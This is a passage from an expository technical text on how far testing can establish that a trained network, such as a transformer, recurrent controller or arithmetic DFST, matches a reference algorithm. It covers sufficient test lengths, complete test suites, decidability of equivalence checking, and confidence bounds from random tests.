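Chen and colleagues then considered a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its data. If it sees the correct answers for all strings up to the sufficient length, it always finds the right rule. With shorter strings, two rules of the permitted size can fit the same data, and a learner that chooses one will be wrong if the other is true. E. M. Gold showed in 1967 that such a learner eventually finds the right rule as the strings get longer. But unless we can compute the sufficient length, we don't know when it has found the right rule.

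Testing every string of up to 2*n* − 2 letters is enough to decide whether two finite automata with *n* states each are equivalent. Together the automata have 2*n* states, which can be grouped by how they respond to short strings. The empty string separates accepting states from rejecting ones, which makes two groups. Allowing one more letter either splits at least one group or changes nothing, and once it changes nothing, longer strings will not either. There can be at most 2*n* groups, so the splitting ends after at most 2*n* − 2 letters.

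For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as balanced brackets, no computable test length is enough. Each test finishes, because a program can always check whether a grammar generates a particular string. But deciding whether two grammars generate the same strings is impossible in general, even if each rule leaves at most one symbol to expand.

### Transformers and the C-RASP language

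Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in transformers, the networks behind current language models, and studied them using C-RASP, a small programming language closely linked to what transformers can compute. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare the result with a constant. Checking whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s needs one layer of counting. Checking that brackets are balanced and at most four deep needs two layers, because the program first compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets at each position and then counts the positions where the comparison failed.

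The one-layer programs that they analyzed accept a string of *n* digits containing *s* ones if

a·s − b·n − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. The sufficient length is at most of the order of T². Chen and colleagues also obtained a bound for a restricted kind of two-layer program with K conditions in its first layer. In this case it is T raised to a power that grows at most in proportion to K.

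In March 2026, a proof appeared that general C-RASP has no computable bound, even with two layers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, based the proof on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No program can decide this for every equation. Any such equation can be broken down into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z, and a string can represent the value of each variable by how often a letter occurs. For example, this string represents 2 × 3 = 6:

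xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters let a C-RASP program check the multiplication by counting. At every y, the lowercase z's must outnumber the capital Z's by the number of x's, and at every Y there must be as many z's as Z's. Yang and colleagues combined such checks into a program that accepts some string exactly when the whole equation has a solution. Deciding whether this program is equivalent to one that rejects every string would decide whether the equation has a solution, so equivalence is undecidable. By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, it follows that no computable test length is enough.

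The two results about two-layer programs are compatible because Chen and colleagues excluded constants from some of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues show that without these constants, a two-layer program can't even check brackets of limited depth.

The negative result also holds for transformers whose attention mechanism, the part that combines information from different positions, becomes more precise as the input gets longer. If every number in the transformer has fixed precision, there is a computable bound, but it is exponential in the transformer's size, and no better bound is possible in the worst case. For example, a one-layer transformer with *p* bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ *a*'s. At 20 bits, it would reject every string shorter than 1,048,576 letters, so tests on those strings could not distinguish it from a transformer that rejects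 everything.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn give more detailed bounds for fixed-precision transformers that receive no information about positions in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026). For two such transformers, they construct an automaton that reads a string and detects any disagreement. The automaton can stay in a state, but it never returns to one it has left. If it can reach a disagreement, it can do so within C letters, where C depends on the sizes of the two transformers. Two transformers that agree on every string of up to C letters therefore agree on all strings.

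The same property severely limits what such transformers can do. As an automaton of this kind reads a long run of 1s, it must eventually settle in one state, so it can't track whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Other automata can do this with only two states, and an adder has to do considerably more.

Testing every string of up to C letters is rarely feasible, so Henry and colleagues also analyzed random samples of strings of up to K letters. For a two-letter alphabet, the sample size their guarantee requires is inversely proportional to the probability of getting at least C heads in K coin tosses. If C is 20, this probability is about one in a million for K = 20 and about 56% for K = 40, so doubling the maximum length reduces the required number of examples by a factor of about 590,000. If K is below 20, there is no guarantee. Their experiments also showed that, for a fixed amount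 of training text, longer examples can be much better than more examples.

However, random samples give a weaker guarantee than exact learning. The guarantee limits the share of random strings on which the learned transformer is wrong, so a fault that affects only a few strings could remain. It also assumes an idealized learner that fits all its examples perfectly, not one trained by gradient descent.

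| Kind of rule | Sufficient length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with *n* states | 2*n* − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Context-free grammars | No computable bound | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP, constants up to T | Order of T² | Chen and colleagues |
| General C-RASP, two or more layers | No computable bound | Yang and colleagues |
| Fixed-precision transformers | Exponential in size | Yang and colleagues |

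### Complete test suites for state machines

Engineers who test circuits and communication software often compare a device whose inner workings they cannot see with a reference state machine. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain that no finite set of tests is enough without a further assumption, because if the longest test has N inputs, the device may follow the reference for N inputs and then do something else. The usual assumption is a limit on the number of states in the device. A test suite is *k*-complete if it exposes every faulty device that has at most *k* more states than the reference.

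M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, independently found a way to construct such suites, now known as the W-method. Each test has three parts:

1. An access sequence, which takes the reference to one of its states. The set C contains one for every state, including the empty sequence for the initial state.
2. Any sequence of at most *k* + 1 inputs.
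3. A distinguishing sequence from a set W, chosen so that any two states of the reference respond differently to at least one member of W.

Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate the method with a four-state automaton that accepts strings of *a*'s and *b*'s whose second-to-last letter is *a*. Here C consists of the empty string, *a*, *aa* and *ab*, while W consists of the empty string and *a*. If we assume that the device has no more than four states, so that *k* = 0, combining the three parts in every possible way gives 14 different tests:

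the empty string, a, b, aa, ab, ba, aaa, aab, aba, abb, aaaa, aaba, abaa, abba

Any automaton with at most four states that classifies these 14 strings correctly is correct on every string. Testing all strings up to length 2*n* − 2 = 6 would take 127 tests.

The method works because a device that passes must respond to W as the reference does. The access sequences therefore lead to as many different states in the device as the reference has, which leaves at most *k* others. Extending these sequences by one input at a time reaches at least one new state each time until none are left, so *k* more inputs are enough to reach them all. One further input tries every transition out of every state, and W checks where it leads.

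We can apply the method to a controller for addition if we take it off the grid and feed it readings directly. The 14-state controller has three more states than the adder, so we need *k* = 3 and up to four inputs in the middle part. The suite then includes the readings 1, 1, 1, 1, and the fourth reveals the fault. But tests off the grid compare whole policies, so the correct 17-state controller would fail as soon as a test began with a blank. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) studies suites for machines that can receive only certain input sequences.

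For a fixed *k*, the suite's size is polynomial in the size of the reference, but it grows exponentially with *k*. With two input letters, there are 3 possible middle parts for *k* = 0, 4,095 for *k* = 10 and more than four billion for *k* = 30. The 89-state controller has 78 more states than the adder and can read four symbols, so a suite guaranteed to expose it by this method would have more than 10⁴⁷ middle parts.

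Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. In the 1950s, Edward Moore described machines that work like combination locks and behave differently only after one sequence of inputs. To rule out a lock with a combination of 20 binary digits, a tester who cannot look inside has to try all 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

The limit on states is also hard to justify. Chow left it to human judgment, usually based on the design being tested. Vaandrager and Melse object that there is normally no sensible way to limit the states of an unseen device to a small number, since one more yes-or-no variable can double them. The same problem affects automata learning, where a test suite often replaces Angluin's oracle and its confirmation depends on the assumed limit being correct. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes *k*-completeness as a common working assumption in that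 field. Numerical precision limits the number of states in a trained network, but that limit is far too large for a test suite.

Vaandrager and Melse therefore propose assuming instead that every state of the device lies within *k* inputs of a state that one of the access sequences reaches. For a turnstile that accepts a coin or a push and has two access sequences, *k* = 10 allows devices with up to 3,071 states, compared with 12 under the old assumption. They prove that the W-method and several of its successors already produce complete suites for this much larger class, so the additional coverage requires no extra tests. Three other well-known methods, designed to produce smaller suites, sometimes miss faults in devices of this class.

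The new assumption helps less with long counters and combination locks, whose last states are many inputs away from the start. Every state of the 89-state controller can be reached in at most 39 readings from a state that the adder's shortest access sequences reach. The assumption therefore reduces the number of middle parts from more than 10⁴⁷ to about 10²⁴, which is still far too many to test.

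## Finite models: decidable in principle, costly in practice

A trained network holds its state in a fixed number of bits, so its controller has finitely many states. Computers can compare finite-state machines completely, so undecidability seems irrelevant to any network that runs on real hardware.

However, the agents S₁ and S₀ also have finitely many states, and trace agreement is still undecidable for such agents because the grid gives them unlimited memory. A program can decide whether whole policies agree, and if they do, the traces also agree.

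### Comparing two state tables

The program feeds the same readings to both controllers and lists the pairs of states that they can reach together:

1. Start the list with the pair of initial states.
2. Take the next pair on the list and look up both controllers' actions for each symbol.
3. If the actions for any symbol differ, report a difference and stop.
4. Otherwise, add each pair of next states to the list, unless it is already there.
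5. Repeat from step 2. If no pairs are left, the controllers act alike on every sequence of readings.

A controller with *m* states and one with *n* states have only *m* × *n* pairs of states between them, so the search always ends. It finds any difference that exists, because every sequence of readings up to the first difference leads through pairs on the list.

For example, take the toy reference that turns a row of binary digits into zeros. It has one state, Out, for walking right and another, Back, for returning. Suppose a learned controller has three states. On the way out it alternates between Even and Odd, depending on how many digits it has read, and it also returns in a state Back. The search compares these actions:

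| Pair of states | Reading 0 | Reading 1 | Reading a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, Even | both write 0, move right; next pair Out, Odd | both write 0, move right; next pair Out, Odd | both move left; next pair Back, Back |
| Out, Odd | both write 0, move right; next pair Out, Even | both write 0, move right; next pair Out, Even | both move left; next pair Back, Back |
| Back, Back | both move left; same pair | both stop | both stop |

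After nine comparisons there are no new pairs, so the controllers act alike on all sequences of readings, however long.

Controller Q from the earlier example fails this test, although it produces the same trace as the reference on every valid input. The search reaches the pair (Back, Back), where the reference stops on reading a 1 but Q moves left. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the traces differ.

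We can relax the test if we can rule out some readings. The toy reference never reads a 1 after its first blank, so the search can skip that reading in the pair Back, Back, and then Q passes. This is still a proof, because the first difference between two traces always follows a sequence of readings that the reference can produce. But someone has to find such a rule and prove it, which is harder for an adder than for this toy.

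The search takes almost no time for small tables. The 11-state adder and a 17-state controller have at most 187 pairs of states, which with four symbols require at most 748 comparisons. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that checking whether two deterministic finite automata are equivalent takes polynomial time. For nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no one knows a polynomial-time method.

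### Counting states and inputs

A network's state table is far larger. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network whose state consists of D numbers of *k* bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. In 2026, Papazov and colleagues trained DFSTs for binary addition whose state consists of 11 numbers of 32 bits each, which gives 2³⁵² possible encodings, or about 10¹⁰⁶. A computer checking a billion encodings per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10²⁷.

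The search visits only the states that the controller can reach, which may be far fewer. The comparison would be easy if the vector took only a few thousand values, but the definition of a DFST doesn't guarantee this, because rounding can make the vector slightly different each time the controller returns to the same stage of the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues call these machines "prohibitively large" and extract small controllers from them before attempting a proof.

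The order in which the computer does the arithmetic also matters. Floating-point addition rounds after every step, so adding the same terms in a different order can give a different sum. A DFST can update its vector one reading at a time, or it can process a whole trace in parallel by multiplying groups of matrices first. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they may define different finite-state machines. A proof about one would not automatically apply to the other.

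Another option is to limit the size of the inputs and test them all. Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs, which a computer can check in moments. But there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten decimal digits, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. Each further digit multiplies the time by 100. The result would still cover only numbers up to the chosen length.

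### Equal scores

The DFST's simple arithmetic allows a much faster comparison if we look at its scores instead of its actions. After the readings x₀ to xₜ, the scores for writing each symbol are

ŝₜ = B[xₜ] A[xₜ₋₁] ⋯ A[x₀] h₀

For a given last reading, each score is the output of a weighted automaton. Such an automaton starts with a vector, multiplies it by one matrix for each letter it reads, and outputs a fixed weighted sum of the resulting numbers. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) describes how to decide whether two weighted automata give the same value on every input.

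We apply the method to two DFSTs by joining their state vectors, of n₁ and n₂ numbers, into one vector of n₁ + n₂ numbers. Starting from the initial vector, we apply the update for each symbol and keep the result only if it is not a weighted sum of vectors we already have. We can keep at most n₁ + n₂ vectors, the dimension of the space. Every vector the two DFSTs can reach is a weighted sum of the ones we kept. Since the scores are also linear, checking whether they agree on the kept vectors tells us whether they agree on all sequences of readings.

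Suppose there is only one symbol. The first DFST stores the number 1 and doubles it each time it reads the symbol. Its score is that number. The second stores (1, 1) and replaces both numbers with their sum at each reading. Its score is the first number. The joint vector (1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 2, 2), which is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so we keep only (1, 1, 1). Both scores are 1 at that vector, so the two DFSTs have equal scores after any number of readings.

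Kiefer traces this kind of equivalence check to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. Textbooks of the 1970s described an exponential-time algorithm, and in 1992 Wen-Guey Tzeng gave an explicit polynomial-time one. Tzeng's algorithm works for rational weights, which include every ordinary floating-point number. For two DFSTs with 11 numbers each, it would keep at most 22 vectors, even though each controller has about 10¹⁰⁶ possible states in 32-bit arithmetic.

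This test is even stricter than the search over pairs of states. A perfect DFST built from the reference's table gives the correct action a score of 1 and every other action 0. A trained DFST might give 0.98 and 0.01 instead. Both choose the same action, but their scores differ, so almost any trained network would fail the test.

Two DFSTs pass the equivalence test if they differ only in their internal coordinates, as when an invertible matrix G relates them. Kiefer also proves a converse that goes back to Schützenberger. If two weighted automata always compute equal values, and each has the smallest possible dimension for those values, then such a matrix relates them.

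### Equal choices in exact arithmetic

A DFST acts on its highest score, and this last step makes the comparison undecidable if the arithmetic is exact. We can show this using probabilistic automata, which move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol they read. The threshold problem asks whether such an automaton accepts any string with a probability above a given limit. According to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024), Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved in 1969 that no program can decide this.

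Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a short proof for the version that asks for a probability of at least the limit. It starts from the Post Correspondence Problem, a puzzle about numbered pairs of words. For example, take these three pairs:

1. 1 and 101
2. 10 and 00
3. 011 and 11

The task is to find a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined in order, form the same string as their second words. Here the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 works because both sides give 101110011. No program can decide, for every list of pairs, whether a solution exists.

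A probabilistic automaton with two states can store a binary string in a probability. Let *p* be the probability of being in the second state, which starts at 0. On reading 0, the automaton changes *p* to *p*/2, and on reading 1, it changes *p* to (*p* + 1)/2. After 110, *p* is 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, so the digits after the point are the string in reverse.

For any sequence of pairs, let *p* encode the string of first words in this way and *q* the string of second words. A larger automaton can accept with probability *r* = (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when *p* = *q*. After a small recoding of the words, *p* = *q* only if the two strings are identical. Another automaton can accept with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most 1/4 and reaches 1/4 only if *r* = 1/2. This automaton therefore accepts some string with probability at least 1/4 exactly when the puzzle has a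 solution.

Rote proves that the threshold problem is undecidable even for automata with six states and four input symbols, if each state *i* has an output value fᵢ between 0 and 1. The acceptance probability is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of being in each state. The threshold can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, and we use 1/2 here.

We can turn any such automaton into a DFST with six numbers. Its vector *h* holds the probabilities of the six states, and A[x] contains the transition probabilities for the symbol *x*. Let p₁ to p₆ be the entries of A[x] *h*, which are the probabilities after reading *x*. We choose B[x] so that the scores are

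write 1: f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + ⋯ + f₆p₆

write 0: (p₁ + p₂ + ⋯ + p₆)/2 = 1/2

All other symbols get a score of 0. The DFST always moves right and stops at the first blank. It writes 1 if the acceptance probability so far is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below. Either output works at exactly 1/2, because Rote's theorem holds whether or not that probability counts as accepted.

We can compare this DFST with a reference that moves right, writes 0 over every symbol and stops at the first blank. Any nonempty string of the four symbols can be the input, so the two have the same trace on every input exactly when the automaton never accepts a string. A program that could decide trace agreement for all six-number DFSTs, even with only this reference, would therefore solve the threshold problem. Papazov and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the result follows from their definitions and Rote's theorem.

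The undecidability proof depends on unlimited precision. After a thousand readings, two probabilities may differ only in their thousandth binary digit, and 32-bit arithmetic would round the difference away. With rounding, the DFST is a finite-state machine, so we can decide whether it matches this reference. But in practice the search could have to examine up to 10⁵⁸ states, even if the DFST stores only six 32-bit numbers.

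### Recurrent networks

The test for equal scores depends on the DFST's updates being linear. Many recurrent networks also use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. For such networks, even the question of whether two of them assign the same weight to every string is undecidable.

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, which proved this, also found that no program can determine in general whether the weights a network assigns to all finite strings add up to 1, whether a smaller network would assign the same weights, or which string has the highest weight. If the weights do add up to 1, a program can find the highest-weighted string, but no computable function of the network's description bounds that string's length.

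Bollig shows how a ReLU network can imitate any probabilistic automaton. Each number in the network's state stores the probability of one automaton state, and ReLU sets to 0 the probabilities of states that the latest symbol cannot lead to. Therefore, no program can decide for every such network whether it accepts at least one string. If we replace ReLU with a step function that only outputs 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states, so the problem is decidable.

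All these undecidability results assume exact arithmetic, as does the one by Marzouk and de la Higuera about the coin-flipping automaton.

### Proofs about feedforward networks

Feedforward networks take a fixed number of inputs and have no loops. Researchers have built programs, called verifiers, that prove properties of particular trained networks of this kind. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether a property ψ(f(x)) holds for every *x* in a set X of permitted inputs, where *f* is the network. A verifier usually looks for a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout X, even if X is infinite.

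Most work in this field concerns properties such as robustness, which means that small changes to an image should not change its classification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that proving a network fully correct is usually unrealistic, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat. Arithmetic and sorting do have mathematical definitions, so for these tasks we can ask for a proof of functional correctness, like the one Alan Turing gave in 1949 for a program that computes factorials.

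Bollig gives a network with three ReLU neurons that returns the larger of two numbers:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂. If x₁ is larger, the first term adds x₁ − x₂ and the result is x₁. Otherwise the first term is 0 and the result is x₂. These two cases prove that the network is correct for all pairs of real numbers, which no finite number of tests could do. Another network in Bollig's notes has the same layout but less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, which are close to the maximums but not exact.

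In principle, a verifier can handle any ReLU network this way. Each neuron is either on or off, and once we know which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear formula. Bollig uses this to show that a program can decide whether two ReLU networks choose the same answer for every input in a region defined by linear inequalities. But a network with 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, so verifiers try to avoid examining them one by one.

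*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proved that deciding whether two networks' outputs always stay within a small amount ε of each other is coNP-complete. Given an input where the outputs differ by more than ε, we can check it quickly. But no algorithm can confirm in polynomial time that no such input exists unless P equals NP, which is still an open question.

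A constraint solver can compare two networks by checking whether any input makes their outputs differ. If none does, the networks are equivalent. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) tested this by comparing networks with identical copies of themselves, and the solver found every pair equivalent. But for networks that classify handwritten digits, the checks took so much longer that the researchers ran each only once.

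Other verifiers calculate bounds on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs at once. Bounds calculated separately for each network can be too loose to prove equivalence. If each network's output lies between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that their difference lies between −1 and 1, even if the networks are identical. Differential verification tracks the difference itself from layer to layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with two copies of a small network, in which the difference starts at 0 and stays at 0 through every layer, which proves that they are equivalent. Its method uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides that enclose all the values a layer can produce, and builds on *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024).

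Because these shapes also include values that never occur, a verifier may fail to prove an equivalence that is true. *SimCert* (2026) notes that methods of this kind generally give up completeness to handle larger networks. Splitting the region into smaller parts can make the limits tighter but takes more work. This is the idea behind branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies to comparisons of this type.

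Some tools address the narrower problem of whether two implementations of the same large language model perform the same computation. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that rewrite one computation step by step into the other. Such a proof can rule out certain programming errors, but it cannot show that the model has learned the right algorithm.

A verifier for feedforward networks could also check a recurrent controller if we limit the number of steps. We would write out each step as a separate layer and add the contents of the grid to the formula. The schoolbook adder takes about 350 steps for two ten-digit numbers, so the formula would contain about 350 copies of the controller, each with its own choice of symbol and move. The verifier could check many of the 10²⁰ inputs together instead of running them one at a time, but eleven-digit addition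 would need a new and longer proof.

### Transformers

A transformer accepts inputs of any length, so verifying one involves infinitely many strings. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied an idealized transformer in which each position reads from only one other position, the one with the highest attention score. They proved that deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the transformers in the worst case. Unlike the result for feedforward networks, this one does not depend on whether P equals NP.

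The proof relies on the fact that small transformers can check very long counters. For example, one can accept only strings of this form, where each aᵢ is a letter:

0000a₁#0001a₂#0010a₃# ⋯ #1111a₁₆#

At each # sign, the transformer looks up the previous # and checks that the binary number has gone up by one. The shortest string it accepts has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total. With an *n*-digit counter, the string must have 2ⁿ blocks.

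Bergsträßer and colleagues placed many such rows one after another and had a transformer compare each row with the one before it. This lets it check the run of a Turing machine that counts with 2ⁿ digits. The transformer's size is polynomial in *n*, but the shortest string it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 10¹⁹ for *n* = 6. On all shorter strings, it behaves exactly like a transformer that rejects everything.

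The idealized model is at least as powerful as fixed-precision transformers with the usual softmax attention, which averages over many positions. Yang and colleagues showed that an exponential test length is enough for some of these transformers.

Without a limit on precision, the problem can be undecidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, found that no program can decide whether a transformer of the kind theorists commonly study accepts any input. If every number has a fixed width, the question becomes decidable, but in some cases it is NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proved another undecidability result for a very simple kind of transformer that has no information about the order of its input.

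These are worst-case results, and a particular transformer may be much easier to verify. Since the proof of EXPSPACE-hardness relies on transformers with enormous counters, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot represent such counters. They describe verifying transformers in practice as still "largely out of reach", unlike verifying feedforward networks, for which researchers hold an annual competition.

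## What a run of passed random tests establishes

Complete test suites are too large for most trained networks, so researchers usually compare a network with the reference algorithm on a random sample of inputs. A network that passes every test may still make errors on other inputs, but we can calculate how high its error rate could plausibly be.

### Ten passes and ten thousand

Let *p* be the network's failure rate, the probability that an input drawn from the test distribution exposes an error. If we draw N inputs independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A network that fails on half of all inputs passes ten tests about once in a thousand attempts, but one that fails on 10% of inputs passes them 35% of the time. To find the rate at which N passes would happen only 5% of the time, we solve

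(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If a model passes all N independent random tests, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For large N, this is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
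| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

A network with a failure rate above 26% would pass ten random tests in a row less than 5% of the time. We can't conclude from ten passes that there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 26%, because that probability also depends on how common faulty networks were to begin with.

In 2026, Papazov and colleagues tested arithmetic networks on ten random pairs of numbers at each length L. Both numbers have exactly L digits, each digit is equally likely to take any value, and the network must match every action in the reference's trace, including the stop. Testing starts at the largest length, 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. A network that passes there scores "at least 5,000" or "at least 1,000", and testing ends. A network with the top score for addition has therefore passed on ten pairs of that length, so at 95% confidence it could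 still fail on up to 26% of random 5,000-digit pairs. If it had passed on 10,000 pairs, the limit would be 0.03%.

If a network fails at the largest length, a binary search looks for the longest numbers the network can handle. The search assumes that a network that passes at one length also passes at every shorter length. But a network that fails on 7% of pairs at every length has a roughly even chance of passing each round of ten pairs, so its score would depend largely on chance.

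The 2025 test by Papazov and colleagues used five random pairs of numbers with exactly *m* digits and five with at most *m* digits. The 26% limit here applies to the average of the failure rates for the two kinds of pair. For pairs with exactly *m* digits, five passes limit the failure rate to 45%. The other five pairs may not have been much shorter, because nine out of ten decimal numbers with at most *m* digits have exactly *m* if every number is equally likely to be drawn.

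The limit also assumes independent tests. In the 2026 test, the random seed, the task and the length determine the ten pairs, so repeating the test with the same seed gives the same pairs and no new evidence.

Choosing the best of several networks also raises the limit on the failure rate. The 2026 experiments included nine DFSTs for each arithmetic task, trained with different settings. Suppose all nine fail on 26% of pairs and we test each on its own ten pairs. The chance that at least one passes all ten tests is 37%. To keep the risk of being misled by any of the nine at 5%, we would have to raise the limit from 26% to about 40%.

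### Fifty million steps in one run

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers takes about 50 million steps, so a network that adds ten such pairs correctly has taken about 500 million correct actions in a row. If each action were an independent test, the upper limit on the failure rate per action would be six in a billion.

The actions in a run are far from independent. The binary adder has 11 states and four symbols, so its table has at most 44 entries, and a run of 50 million steps uses the average entry more than a million times. If an entry in an explicit controller is correct, using it again will never reveal an error. All the steps in a run also involve the same two numbers. The 89-state controller described earlier, which fails when the right-hand number has 30,029 digits, handles every pair of 5,000-digit numbers correctly, so testing it on ten thousand such pairs would produce about 500 billion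 correct steps without revealing the fault.

For a trained DFST, though, the later steps do provide evidence. Its state is a vector of rounded numbers, and small deviations could build up until the wrong action gets the highest score. Butler and Finelli (1993) pointed out a similar problem in ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*: a design flaw may corrupt the internal state long before it causes a wrong output. A run of fifty million correct actions is impressive for a network trained on numbers of at most three digits. It shows that no deviation caused an error within the run, but one could still cause an error after 60 million steps.

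Butler and Finelli also noted that such calculations assume a constant probability of failure. If the probability changes during a run, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more tests.

### The distribution, the length and the execution

A program's failure rate depends on which inputs it receives, so the limit of 26% applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. All nine DFSTs for binary addition passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but four failed on numbers made of one repeated digit. The random test could miss these failures because both numbers repeat a single digit in only four of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pairs of 5,000-digit binary numbers.

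The limit also applies only to the length tested. Since both numbers have exactly 5,000 digits, the test never adds a three-digit number to a 5,000-digit one. Papazov and colleagues point out that a top score does not guarantee correct results on shorter inputs.

The test results also depend on how the computer runs the network. During the tests, the network received readings from the reference's trace instead of walking around a grid itself, and the program checked whether its actions matched. In exact arithmetic, this makes no difference. But the DFST tests processed readings in parallel, in blocks of 8,192, while an agent on a grid has to process them one at a time. The step-by-step version also rescales the state vector to keep the numbers stable, and the parallel version does not. Because rounding can make the two versions behave differently, Papazov and colleagues limit their results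 to "the recorded execution mode".

### Infinitely many lengths

A tester could cover every length by choosing the length at random too, but no distribution can give every length the same probability. If that probability were zero, the probabilities would sum to 0 instead of 1, and if it were positive, their sum would exceed 1 after enough lengths.

Any distribution must therefore make some lengths more likely than others, and it gives almost all its weight to finitely many of them. The probabilities of length 1, length 2 and so on add up to 1, so the running total passes 99.9% at some length. Only finitely many inputs are that length or shorter, and all the longer ones together have a probability below 0.1%. The same is true for any other figure below 100%.

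For example, we could toss a coin after each digit to decide whether to add another. More than 99.9% of the numbers would then have at most ten digits. A distribution that favors long numbers more strongly gives length L the probability

1 / (L · (L + 1))

Here 99.9% of numbers have at most 999 digits. If we choose the length of the right-hand number this way, the 89-state controller fails on about two pairs in a billion, so we would need to test about 550 million pairs on average to find the fault. If we choose the length by coin flips, the probability of a 30,029-digit number is less than 1 in 10⁹⁰⁰⁰.

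Both distributions give every length a nonzero probability, so testing forever would almost certainly find any fault. Agreement on every input means a failure rate of exactly zero, but the upper limit on that rate after N passes is always above zero.

### Random examples instead of an oracle

Angluin also worked out how many random examples can stand in for the oracle that judges a learner's candidate descriptions. If a candidate is wrong about one of the examples, that example serves as the counterexample. If it is right about all of them, the learner accepts it and stops. For the *i*-th candidate, the number of examples is

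qᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

rounded up to a whole number. Here ε is the highest acceptable failure rate, and δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a candidate that is worse than that.

A candidate with a failure rate above ε passes all qᵢ tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^qᵢ, which is no more than δ/2ⁱ. The probability that at least one such candidate passes all its tests is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + ⋯ = δ.

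With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first candidate needs 369 examples and the tenth needs 993. A single candidate fixed in advance would need only 299. The extra examples are needed because each new candidate gives the learner another chance to accept a bad one. Choosing the best of nine networks had the same problem. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) applies the same formula to computer programs, but uses δ for the confidence, so 1 − δ appears in the logarithm.

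Exact learning thus becomes probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately" means a failure rate of at most ε, and "probably" means that the learner achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ.

One of Angluin's examples shows how much weaker this standard is. The learner has to find one secret string among all binary strings of *n* digits. If it can only ask an oracle "is it this one?", it may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. A PAC learner instead receives random strings, each labeled as secret or not, and the number it needs grows only in proportion to *n*. If the secret string never comes up, the learner names any string it has not seen. With 20 digits and all strings equally likely, this guess is almost certainly wrong. But a wrong guess misclassifies only two of the 1,048,576 strings, the guessed one and the secret one, so the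 error is far below a limit of ε = 1%.

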